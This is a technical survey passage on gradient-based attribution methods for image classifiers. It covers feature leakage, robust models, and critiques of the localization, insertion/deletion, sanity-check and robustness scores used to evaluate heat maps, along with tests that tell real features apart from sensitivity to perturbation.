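Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, test the assumption that input variables with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. Their procedure compares the pixels with the largest gradients directly with those with the smallest:

1. Train a model, and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score.
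2. Make one copy of the data set that keeps only the top k% of the pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new model of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A positive result supports the assumption, and a random ranking would give zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for telling the classes apart than those with the largest. Simpler networks gave positive results on house numbers for every k below 100%, but on pictures of clothing their gradients did no better than a random ranking. Robust models gave positive results on all four data sets, and training against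 larger perturbations increased the difference.

The retrained models show which pixels carry information about the label, but these may not be the pixels the original model used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test the assumption conclusively without knowing what the model has learned, so they built a data set in which they do know. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes.

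Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy on these images, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They conclude that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, and call this feature leakage.

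The gradient describes the model correctly here. A network that has to find a digit in either block will probably respond if part of a digit appears in the block with the square. But no image in the data set has digit strokes in both blocks, so the gradient describes the response to an unrealistic change. A reference that differs from the input only in the digit would remove the problem, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) would be zero throughout the block with the square.

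Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified case. In its smallest version, an input has ten variables. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the class, and the other nine are 0. They show that a very wide network with one hidden layer and the largest possible margin has equally large gradients for all five variables that can carry the signal, and zero gradients for the other five. In their experiment, an ordinary network's gradients had the same pattern, while those of a network trained to withstand changes of 0.35 per variable highlighted only the variable that carried the signal.

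Two simple functions show how this can happen. The sum of the first five variables classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of them. But if an attacker lowers all five by 0.35, an input of class 1 scores 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and is misclassified. A robust alternative moves each variable toward zero by 0.35, stopping at zero, before adding them up. Under the same attack, the input scores 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 and is still classified correctly. On the original input, the robust function's gradient is 1 for the variable with the signal and 0 for the other four, because small changes to those four have no effect.

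In this example, both functions classify every real input correctly. The all-zero reference reveals this agreement by giving the signal variable all the credit in both functions, since the other variables are already 0. The nearest point with a score of 0, in Euclidean distance, gives that variable 20% of the credit in the sum and 100% in the robust alternative, so the nearest-boundary reference reveals how the functions differ on inputs that never occur.

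### Why robust training aligns gradients with the data

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes that the gradients of robust models look like the objects people see because these models are robust mainly off the data manifold. The paper calls a model off-manifold robust if random noise at right angles to the manifold changes its output much less than unrestricted random noise does.

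They prove that for very small noise, this property is equivalent to having gradients along the manifold. The change in output is then about ∇f·u for noise u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖², and noise off the manifold contributes σ²‖∇f_off‖² of it, where ∇f_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The ratio of the two is

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

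which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. The theorem therefore says that two descriptions of the gradient are the same. It doesn't say why training would produce such a gradient.

For that, Srinivas and colleagues look at the training objective. Suppose training penalizes the squared length of the gradient. A model needs some gradient along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so shortening that part eventually makes the fit worse. The off-manifold part can be removed without affecting the fit. Among the three models at the start of this section, which fit real data equally well, the squared lengths are 2, 4 and 20,002, so the penalty favours x₁ + x₂. Srinivas and colleagues present this as an argument, not a proof, and support it with experiments.

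They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at many strengths, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder. The results fell into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** The models are accurate, but they respond more to random changes off the manifold than to changes along it.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** The response to off-manifold changes has fallen below the response to changes along the manifold, which has stayed about the same. The models are still accurate.
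- **Excessive robustness.** The response to changes along the manifold falls too, and accuracy falls steeply with it.

The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier possible with full knowledge of how the data arise. Srinivas and colleagues argue that its gradients lie on what they call the signal manifold, which leaves out anything unrelated to the label. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds, for example, the best classifier doesn't respond to even a realistic change of background. The researchers expect the gradients of moderately robust models to behave similarly.

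To test this, they compared gradients with the output of a diffusion model, which estimates the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. The resemblance was greatest in the middle regime and lower on both sides. This supports the account, but it tests alignment with the data better than alignment with the signal. By Bayes' rule, for class y,

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

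The left side is what the best classifier responds to. The diffusion model supplies only the first term on the right, which also includes whatever makes a background look more typical. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this term is a stand-in for the left side. In a smaller but more direct experiment, they added the letter A to images of digits as a distraction. A robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary network was.

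If the autoencoder can't reproduce a faint pattern that predicts the label, the experiment counts the model's response to that pattern as off-manifold. A robust model that has stopped using a non-robust feature would then look the same as one that has stopped responding to meaningless static, except that losing the feature might lower accuracy.

### How far robust gradients agree with the boundary

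Wang and colleagues argue that in a robust model, the gradient at an input is nearly perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary, so ordinary attributions already contain what boundary-based ones provide. They measured the Euclidean distance between each ordinary attribution and its boundary-based counterpart for ResNet50 networks on ImageNet. The robust networks differ in the perturbations allowed in training.

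| Attributions compared | Standard | Robust, Euclidean distance 3.0 | Robust, 4/255 per variable | Robust, 8/255 per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input and at the nearest boundary point | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
| Integrated gradients and Adversarial Gradient Integration | 13.52 | 0.36 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients and boundary-based integrated gradients | 17.07 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.45 |

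The fall from 17.07 to 0.69 is large, but these distances depend on the lengths of the attribution maps as well as their directions. Any two maps with a length of at most 0.34 are within 0.69 of each other, whatever their directions. Wang and colleagues do not report rescaling the maps to a common length before measuring the distances.

Robust models probably have shorter gradients. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) includes a lemma that the distance to a linear boundary is the score difference divided by the length of the gradient. Wang and colleagues found that the average distance from the input to the boundary point was 0.548 for the standard network and 2.617 for the robust network in the third column. If both networks were roughly linear over these distances and had equal score differences, the robust network's gradients would be about a fifth as long.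 That alone would reduce the distance between two of its gradients by a factor of nearly five, compared with the observed factor of 21.

Robust networks also tend to be less confident, which suggests smaller score differences and even shorter gradients. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports confidence of 60% to 70% for robust networks on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks. So the gradient's direction may well agree better with the boundary in robust models, but the published distances don't show by how much. The angle between the two attributions would have been a better measure.

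The comparison also uses the score of only one class. The gradient of the difference between two classes' scores is perpendicular to the boundary between them, but Wang and colleagues take the gradient of the original class's score at the boundary point. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument implies that this gradient can point in any direction without the boundary moving. The first row of the table therefore shows that the gradient of one score changes little between the input and the boundary, which is weaker than showing that it aligns with the boundary.

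Wang and colleagues conclude that with robust models, integrated gradients can give practically the same explanations as the boundary-based version, which takes more computation. Similar gradients aren't enough to ensure this, because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the reference, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The attributions therefore depend on the reference even in the linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere. Training a robust model removes only one reason why attributions vary with the reference.

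### What the gradients of a robust model explain

A robust model may have clearer attributions because it uses different features. In the informative data set for the linear model, the 400 weak variables help to predict the class. But if an attacker can change every variable by 0.098, about twice the typical size of a weak variable, each weak variable hurts the model's predictions more than it helps them, and a linear model trained against this attack would give all of them a weight of zero. The first variable then gets 100% of the credit under any of the references considered here. This attribution is correct for the robust model, but in the standard model the weak variables supply half of the score for the typical input of class A.

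Someone who can deploy the robust model and accept any loss of accuracy can use its clearer maps, but those maps can't simply be used to explain the standard model. Several recent methods come close to doing this. For example, Zaher and colleagues measure distances with robust ImageNet networks because they expect those networks' gradients to follow the data manifold.

One experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret seems to support borrowing another network's gradients. They used the gradients of each of the four CIFAR-100 networks to choose the pixels least relevant to the ordinary network, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the images. It classified them more accurately when the pixels were chosen using gradients from the two networks with cleaner maps than when they were chosen using its own.

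This is evidence that the networks share many features, which is plausible because they have the same design and training data. It also shows that the ordinary gradient is a poor guide to the network's behaviour. But any map that picks out unimportant areas, such as plain background, would score well in this experiment, even one drawn by someone who has never seen the network. The experiment wouldn't reveal a feature that only the ordinary network uses, unless the borrowed map happened to mark that feature's pixels as irrelevant.

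SmoothGrad changes the model less visibly. Sarpong and Commey note that, under mild conditions, averaging gradients over noisy inputs gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model. The smoothed model's output at each input is the original model's average output over the same noise. A map that SmoothGrad has cleared of speckle therefore describes the smoothed model correctly, but whether it also describes the original depends on whether the speckle came from features.

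Newer and more capable vision models may not solve the problem by themselves. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use, and finds no significant correlation between their performance on two benchmarks and how interpretable people find them. With only six models, a moderate correlation could easily be missed, and the interpretability measures don't involve input gradients. But the result is consistent with the proof by Bordt and colleagues that accuracy alone does not align gradients with the data.

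Another option is to keep the standard model and filter its gradient. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space would give (1, 1) for each of the three models at the start of this section, which is correct because they behave alike on real inputs. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) proves that passing a gradient back through a flow model, a type of image generator, removes the off-manifold part if the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold, an assumption the paper calls an idealization. The generator also stretches and rotates what is left, so the result is not a plain projection. Like a search through a generator's codes, the filter may discard a non-robust feature along with the noise.

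## What the usual scores for attributions measure

Supporters of each kind of reference cite scores on which its attributions do best. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a photograph, so every score measures something easier to check, such as agreement with a human-drawn box or the effect of removing pixels. The choice of score can favour one kind of reference whether or not its attributions are right.

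### Localization

A localization score compares the heat map with a region that people have marked. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest attribution lies inside the box around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used this game to test RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and attributes the resulting class probability to the pixels left visible. On one set of photographs, RISE scored 87% for the network VGG16, against 80% for the best competing method.

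Petsiuk and colleagues also explain why this result proves little. If a classifier recognizes cars partly by the road, a map that highlights the road is correct but counts as a miss.

Suppose that, in the linear model with 401 input variables, the first variable lies inside the box and the 400 weak variables lie in the background. For the original input, the share of attribution inside the box is 56% with the realistic reference, 50% with zeros, and 20% or 2.4% with the nearest boundary point. If a generator copies the weak variables unchanged, the share rises to 100%, although those variables supply half of the model's score. Realistic references therefore get higher localization scores, especially when the generator changes only the object.

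A box also can't show which property of the object the model uses. If a classifier recognizes elephants by a skin texture that people can't see, attributions for that texture fall inside the box, just as attributions for the trunk do.

### Insertion and deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion and insertion to score attributions by the model's behaviour instead of human expectations. Deletion replaces pixels with a fill-in value, such as black, a few at a time from the highest attribution to the lowest. The score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and a smaller area is better. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

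For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image because restoring an oval region on a plain background might make the classifier predict a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour because the aim is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

A linear model with three pixels shows how much the fill-in value matters. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

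- The bright pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 10.
- The dark pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of −10, so darkness there counts towards the class.
- The grey pixel has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 4.

The score is 9 − 1 + 2 = 10. With a black reference, integrated gradients give the bright, dark and grey pixels 9, −1 and 2, ranking them bright, grey, dark. With a white reference, they give −1, 9 and −2, ranking them dark, bright, grey. The table uses the average of the four recorded scores instead of the area.

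| Fill-in | Reference behind the ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion average | Scores during insertion | Insertion average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 10, 1, −1, 0 | 2.5 | 0, 9, 11, 10 | 7.5 |
| Black | White | 10, 11, 2, 0 | 5.75 | 0, −1, 8, 10 | 4.25 |
| White | Black | 10, 11, 13, 4 | 9.5 | 4, 3, 1, 10 | 4.5 |
| White | White | 10, 1, 2, 4 | 4.25 | 4, 13, 12, 10 | 9.75 |

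Each ranking wins on both scores when the fill-in matches its reference and loses on both otherwise. *A matter of attitude* (2023) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers. Maps of pixels that would raise the class score if brightened do better when deletion turns pixels black, and maps of pixels that would raise it if darkened do better when deletion turns them white.

In a linear model, integrated gradients always gives the best possible deletion result when its reference is the fill-in image. Replacing pixel i with the fill-in value vᵢ lowers the model's score by wᵢ(xᵢ − vᵢ), which is exactly the pixel's attribution under that reference. Each drop also lowers every later score on the curve, so the best order is to remove the pixels with the largest drops first. The fill-in is therefore a second reference input, and the choice of fill-in largely determines which reference does best.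 Since most researchers use black, grey or blur, insertion and deletion favour the view that the reference should carry no signal.

### How the fill-in changes the rankings

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. When deleted pixels are set to zero, integrated gradients with a zero reference achieves the best possible deletion score, as do three other methods that rank the pixels identically, including RISE. They state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if deletion instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel.

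The second statement has the wrong sign. The noise raises each pixel by 1/2 on average, which changes the score by +wᵢ/2, so the score stays lowest if the pixels with the smallest weights are deleted first, the reverse of the gradient's ranking. The gradient's ranking would be optimal if deletion subtracted the noise, and if the noise averaged zero, every ranking would have the same expected score. The main conclusion still holds, because changing only the sign of the noise turns the best method into the worst.

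Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Their 11 fill-ins for missing pixels included zeros, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the fill-in, while their ranking by insertion score was much more stable.

They don't regard this stability as a sign of quality. At each step, they used the network's activations to measure how far the altered image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. They infer that insertion mainly rewards methods that bring the image's activations back close to those of training images in as few steps as possible.

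A test on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, used nine fill-ins and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and insertion was slightly unstable too. Rankings also depended on the fill-in when the deletion score was subtracted from the insertion score, a remedy other researchers had proposed.

A generated fill-in doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so deletion removes the snow, but the generator restores it because snow is likely given the rest of the picture. The predicted probability of a husky hardly falls, and the correct map scores poorly. A generated fill-in therefore favours maps that highlight the object, as localization scores do.

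Picard and colleagues recommend a fill-in image that produces zero activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They report that it removes more information than the usual fill-ins while staying closer to the training data. But they measure closeness by the same network's activations, so part of this advantage may result from how they chose the image. The new fill-in is another no-signal reference, neutral for the model in much the way Tan proposed.

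The linear result only partly holds for deep networks. It fits the low deletion scores of integrated gradients with a black reference, which were the lowest in the earlier comparisons, but not the method's poor insertion scores. In a linear model with zeros as the fill-in, no ranking could have a better insertion score than the gradient times the input. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for four deep networks on 2,000 ImageNet images, and on three of them a random ranking did better than the gradient times the input.

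Such results arise partly because insertion and deletion test the model on different images. The first few steps largely determine both scores, and those steps use nearly blank images for insertion and nearly intact ones for deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. Elliott and colleagues found that blurring their map improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score, although blurring adds no information about the model. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) stops deletion after 15% of the pixels to keep the images close to realistic ones. This reduces the problem of unfamiliar images but still requires a fill-in value.

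### How removing pixels can act as an attack

Deletion is meant to remove evidence, but it also adds the pattern formed by the replaced pixels to the image. Suppose an elephant covers 1,000 pixels, each contributing 0.004 to a linear score, for a total of 4. The sky covers 2,000 pixels, each with a value of 0.5. Half have a weight of 0.01 and half have a weight of −0.01, arranged like a fine chessboard, so the sky contributes nothing overall.

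Turning the elephant black lowers the score from 4 to 0. Turning only the 1,000 sky pixels with positive weights black lowers it from 4 to −1, because each pixel lowers it by 0.005. The deletion metric therefore rates a map of dots in the sky higher than a map of the elephant. If real skies are smooth, no photograph contains this pattern of dots, and the map of dots shows only the model's sensitivity to perturbation.

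This happens in real networks when an algorithm searches for the best pixels to remove. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest mask that makes a network stop recognizing an image. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another left a pole intact and had sharp marks in the sky. Replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise produced such artefacts more easily than blurring them, because it creates sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by shifting the mask randomly by a few pixels, penalizing rough masks and computing the mask at low resolution.

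Restoring pixels can have the same effect. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) started from a blank image and searched for parts of a photograph of an agama lizard that would make VGG16 predict "limousine". The search succeeded, but it failed once they allowed a neuron to be active only if the original photograph also activated it.

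These experiments show that an attack-like map can get an excellent score, but not that any leading method scores well for this reason. Most attribution methods do not search for the pixels that lower the probability fastest. But deletion somewhat favors using the nearest differently classified input as the reference, since finding that input also means finding the most efficient way to change the output. Elliott and colleagues' map, which comes from an adversarial perturbation, had the best deletion score in their comparison but tied for third on insertion.

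### Unreadable maps with good scores

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) presents SHAPE, a method designed to produce explanations that beat others on insertion and deletion scores but make no sense to people. SHAPE hides about nine tenths of the image behind a random mask, measures how far the class probability falls, and attributes the fall to the hidden pixels. It then averages the results over 6,000 masks. The resulting maps are mostly blotches scattered over the picture.

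They compared these maps with RISE and with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which build heat maps from a late layer's activations and gradients.

| Score and network | SHAPE | RISE | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ResNet50 | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Insertion, ResNet101 | 0.844 | 0.788 | 0.701 | 0.687 |
| Insertion, VGG16 | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.642 | 0.614 |
| Deletion, ResNet50 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.209 | 0.223 |
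| Deletion, ResNet101 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Deletion, VGG16 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.134 | 0.118 |

SHAPE beat Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on every score, and it beat RISE on three of six. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the scores are flawed and that people need to help judge explanations. Their conclusion follows only if the readable maps are more faithful to the network. If a network relies on scattered patterns, an unreadable map may be correct, and asking people to judge it would bring back the bias of localization.

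The maps are "adversarial" only in the sense that they are meant to fool the scores. SHAPE doesn't attack the network, and it is closely related to RISE. Let p be the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible. Let R be the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible, and H the average over the masks that hide it. The average over all masks is then A = pR + (1 − p)H, which is the same for every pixel. RISE assigns the pixel R, and SHAPE assigns it

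f(x) − H = f(x) − A/(1 − p) + pR/(1 − p)

where f(x) is the class probability for the full image. Only R differs between pixels, so with the same kind of masks, and enough of them, the two methods rank the pixels identically. In practice RISE leaves about half of the image visible and SHAPE about a tenth. The blotches must come from this difference or from using too few masks. The experiment is good evidence that a map can score well without being readable, but it doesn't show that adversarial patterns win on these scores.

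### Scores based on small perturbations

Some researchers use an attack to evaluate attributions directly. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) replaces deletion with a one-step attack that changes each pixel by a small fixed amount, as little as 1/255, in the direction of the gradient's sign. In a linear model, the effect of this change is proportional to the size of the pixel's weight and doesn't depend on the pixel's value.

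*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh et al., 2025) examines another such score, Robustness-Sᵣ. It measures the smallest change that flips the prediction when only the input variables with the highest attributions can be changed. A smaller change counts as better. In a linear model, the Euclidean length of this change is f(x) divided by the square root of the sum of the chosen variables' squared weights. In the model with 401 variables, the length is 4 if only the first variable is chosen and 40 if only one of the others is, even for an input in which the first variable is 0.

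In a linear model, both scores reward ranking the variables by the size of their weights. The nearest boundary point gives the same ranking, under either Euclidean distance or the maximum norm, so both scores favour the nearest-input view by construction. Kiourti and colleagues similarly criticize Robustness-Sᵣ because it should favour GreedyAS, an attribution method designed to optimize it. They also found that the score differed substantially between well-trained and poorly trained networks, so it partly measures how easy the network is to fool.

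Their alternative measures how much the attributions change across generated images with a similar class score. This avoids using the attack, but a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score. In their tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and the least faithful, as measured by removing pixels.

### Randomization checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In the parameter check, they replace the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the maps before and after. In the label check, they train a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same in either check, it can't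 be explaining what the network learned.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. This result is useful because people had found such maps convincing.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result when Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3. A bird remained recognizable in the map, and the ranking of the pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar, but the signs changed so much that the correlation between signed attributions fell to about zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also finds a rank correlation near zero as soon as the last layer is randomized.

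The bird stays visible in the map when the weights change because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which doesn't depend on the weights when the reference is black. A realistic reference made without the classifier has the same effect. If it differs from the input only in the mouth, the map highlights the mouth whatever the weights are. When the reference is the nearest boundary point, a linear model's attributions are proportional to the squared weights, so the map doesn't show the input and changes completely with new weights. The parameter check therefore favours the nearest-input view by construction.

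Passing the checks shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it reveals the model's features. A method that coloured the pixels with random numbers seeded with the network's weights would pass both. A method that showed only sensitivity to perturbation would also pass, since that sensitivity changes with the weights. Adebayo and colleagues present the checks only as a way to rule methods out, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats them as a necessary condition.

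Whether a method fails the parameter check can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the check on images that contain both a digit and a shape, using one network trained to classify the digit and another trained to classify the shape. Guided backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for each trained network and looked clearly different for a random one. When an image contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight.

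## Tests that separate a used feature from sensitivity to perturbation

Deletion and insertion scores depend on the value that replaces missing pixels. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid that choice by perturbing pixels instead of removing them. They fix the K input variables with the highest attributions and search for the smallest perturbation of the others that changes the predicted class. If the decision depends on those K variables, the others should have little influence, so the perturbation has to be large. They repeat the search for several values of K and report the area under the curve of perturbation length against K. They pair this measure with the one that Kiourti and colleagues criticize, which perturbs only the top K variables.

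The table gives averages over 100 images for each data set, using Euclidean distance. Hsieh and colleagues designed Greedy-AS to do well on these measures.

| Explanation | Perturbing the rest, digits (higher is better) | Perturbing the top K, digits (lower is better) | Perturbing the rest, ImageNet | Perturbing the top K, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
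| Plain gradient | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | 86.0 | 92.0 | 26.0 | 46.3 |
| Expected gradients | 93.2 | 91.1 | 26.9 | 48.8 |
| Counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues' method | 69.9 | 102.8 | 27.1 | 46.1 |
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 |

On digits, attacking the pixels that change most in the counterfactual is more efficient than attacking random pixels (102.8 against 193.8). But holding those pixels fixed protects the prediction only slightly more than holding random pixels fixed (69.9 against 64.4). This is probably because the smallest perturbation shows only one route to the decision boundary, and an attack can still use others.

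All these figures are upper limits, because the attack may miss the smallest perturbation. A high score can therefore mean that the attack failed.

A bigger problem is that adversarial examples may violate the assumption that perturbing irrelevant variables has little effect. In the linear model with 401 input variables, flipping the class takes a perturbation of length 2 if the first variable is fixed and of length 4 if the 400 weak variables are fixed. Neither length depends on whether the weak variables carry information about the label. Hsieh and colleagues themselves suspect that one competing method got its good deletion score on ImageNet from vulnerable but meaningless patterns. They say their own method also exploits the most vulnerable regions, and they rely on example pictures to argue that these regions can still be meaningful.

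The measure can show that an explanation found the variables the model is sensitive to. To learn whether those variables form a feature, we need information from people, data or other models. The tests below provide it, roughly in order of the effort they require.

### Asking people what the reference shows

In one test, several people who haven't seen the original image or the model's prediction look at the reference and say which class it belongs to, or that they can't tell. This takes a few minutes per image.

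Suppose the model classified the original correctly and gives the reference a new class. If people give the reference the original class, the model has misclassified it, and it is an adversarial example. If they give it the new class, it isn't. If they disagree with one another, the reference may have no true label.

Afterwards, researchers can show people both images and ask what changed, because an adversarial reference can still reveal a feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with two explanations of a classifier that detects smiles. In one, the search alters the mouth until the person is smiling. In the other, the mouth stays the same and a watermark becomes more opaque. People would give the second face its original label, so that reference is adversarial. But if the watermark was correlated with the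 label in the training data, it is a feature that people can see.

People's answers say nothing about changes they can't see, which may be non-robust features or mere sensitivity and may accompany a visible change.

### Changing the attack, the norm and the seed

The next test is to repeat the search with a different attack, distance measure and random start, and to compare the resulting attributions. In the linear model, the first variable's share falls from 20% to 2.4% when only the norm changes, so each figure partly reflects a setting of the search. Gradient-based references in general depend on such settings. Zhuo and Ge, for example, give two ways to normalize each step of their search, one of which changes only the few pixels with the largest gradients.

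Random noise of the same size as the attack's change is also a useful control. When Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, the model misclassified about half of the copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If almost any small change flips an image, the particular change an attack found explains very little.

These repetitions can show that an explanation is unreliable, but they can't show that a reliable one reveals a feature, because both shares are the same in the informative data set as in the uninformative one.

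A more useful test is to change the model's seed, retraining the network from new random weights, and check whether the reference flips the new network's prediction too. In the informative data set, a retrained linear model would again give the weak variables positive weights, so the reference would flip its prediction. In the uninformative data set, the data don't determine the signs of these weights. If the signs come out positive or negative at random, the perturbation that lowers the first model's score by 4 lowers the second model's score by only about 0.1, give or take 0.2. The second model's score starts near 2, so its prediction doesn't change.

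Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) use a version of this test in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They train a copy from different random weights to imitate the explained model, and report how many of the successful flips also flip the copy. For a smile classifier, only 12% to 56% of the flips by three earlier methods also flipped the copy, although all three methods use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic. Realistic references can therefore be adversarial in practice too.

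The paper's own method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), reached 100%. It uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to search for references, which probably gives it an advantage when the results are evaluated with another copy. Without the diffusion model, SCE's rate on a synthetic data set fell from 96% to 41%, so realism does help.

A flip that carries over to another network doesn't prove that the explained model uses a feature, because networks trained on the same data can share the same interference, as in the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that meaningless changes can score well if they transfer between the models used in the evaluation. A flip that doesn't carry over may still reflect a real pattern that the explained model learned and the other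 network missed.

### Comparing with a realistic reference

If an adversarial reference gives credit to a pattern, one test is to recompute the attributions with a realistic reference from the other class. If the pattern keeps its credit, this suggests that the classifier uses it as a feature; otherwise, the original credit probably reflected sensitivity to perturbation. In the linear model, the weak variables keep their credit in the informative data set but lose it in the uninformative one.

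A generated reference can give the wrong answer if the generator copies the pattern unchanged. Real inputs avoid this problem. In the uninformative data set, averaging over 100 of them reduces the credit that the weak variables get by chance from about 0.4 to about 0.04.

Ordinary healthy scans were poor references for Geiger and colleagues because of differences in anatomy. Those differences should matter less here, because we need only the total credit assigned to a pattern chosen in advance.

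One realistic reference may also show only one of several features. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues therefore block the changes their method has already used, so the next reference must differ in another way. For a blond-hair classifier, some references changed the hair colour and others changed male or female facial characteristics. A user who saw only the first kind would have missed that the classifier also responds to gender.

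We can check whether the flipped prediction depends on a faint pattern by separating that pattern from the visible change. We blur the difference between the two images, add only the blurred difference to the original, and run the classifier. If the prediction no longer flips, the visible change was not enough by itself. This doesn't show what the faint remainder is, but we can then apply the other tests to it.

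### Applying the change to other inputs

A change that flips the model's prediction for one image may exploit a quirk of the model near that image. One can test this by adding the same change to many other images of the same class and counting how many predictions flip, again with random changes of equal size for comparison.

A positive result here is easy to overrate, because in a linear model a given change has the same effect on the output for every input, whether or not the change carries any information about the label.

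A negative result can also mislead. Mouths are in different places in different photographs, so pixels that remove one person's smile may only smudge another's chin. Applying the change to a generator's latent code is better, because one direction there can alter each mouth in the right place.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues do this for a whole dictionary of possible changes:

1. Represent each image by the activations of CLIP, a pretrained vision network, and take a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in that space.
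2. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from as few of these directions as possible. Keep only the directions it uses.
3. For each image, move one direction to the most extreme value found in real validation images, on the side that should flip the class. If the linear model predicts a flip, turn the result back into an image.
4. Run the real classifier on the new image. Count a flip only if CLIP confirms that the intended direction moved the right way.

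They applied this to a classifier that separates railway freight cars from passenger cars. A direction labelled "tracks" produced 40 verified flips. They then trained the classifier further on images in which the tracks had changed but the correct label had not. Its average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, cutting the average error rate by about a fifth.

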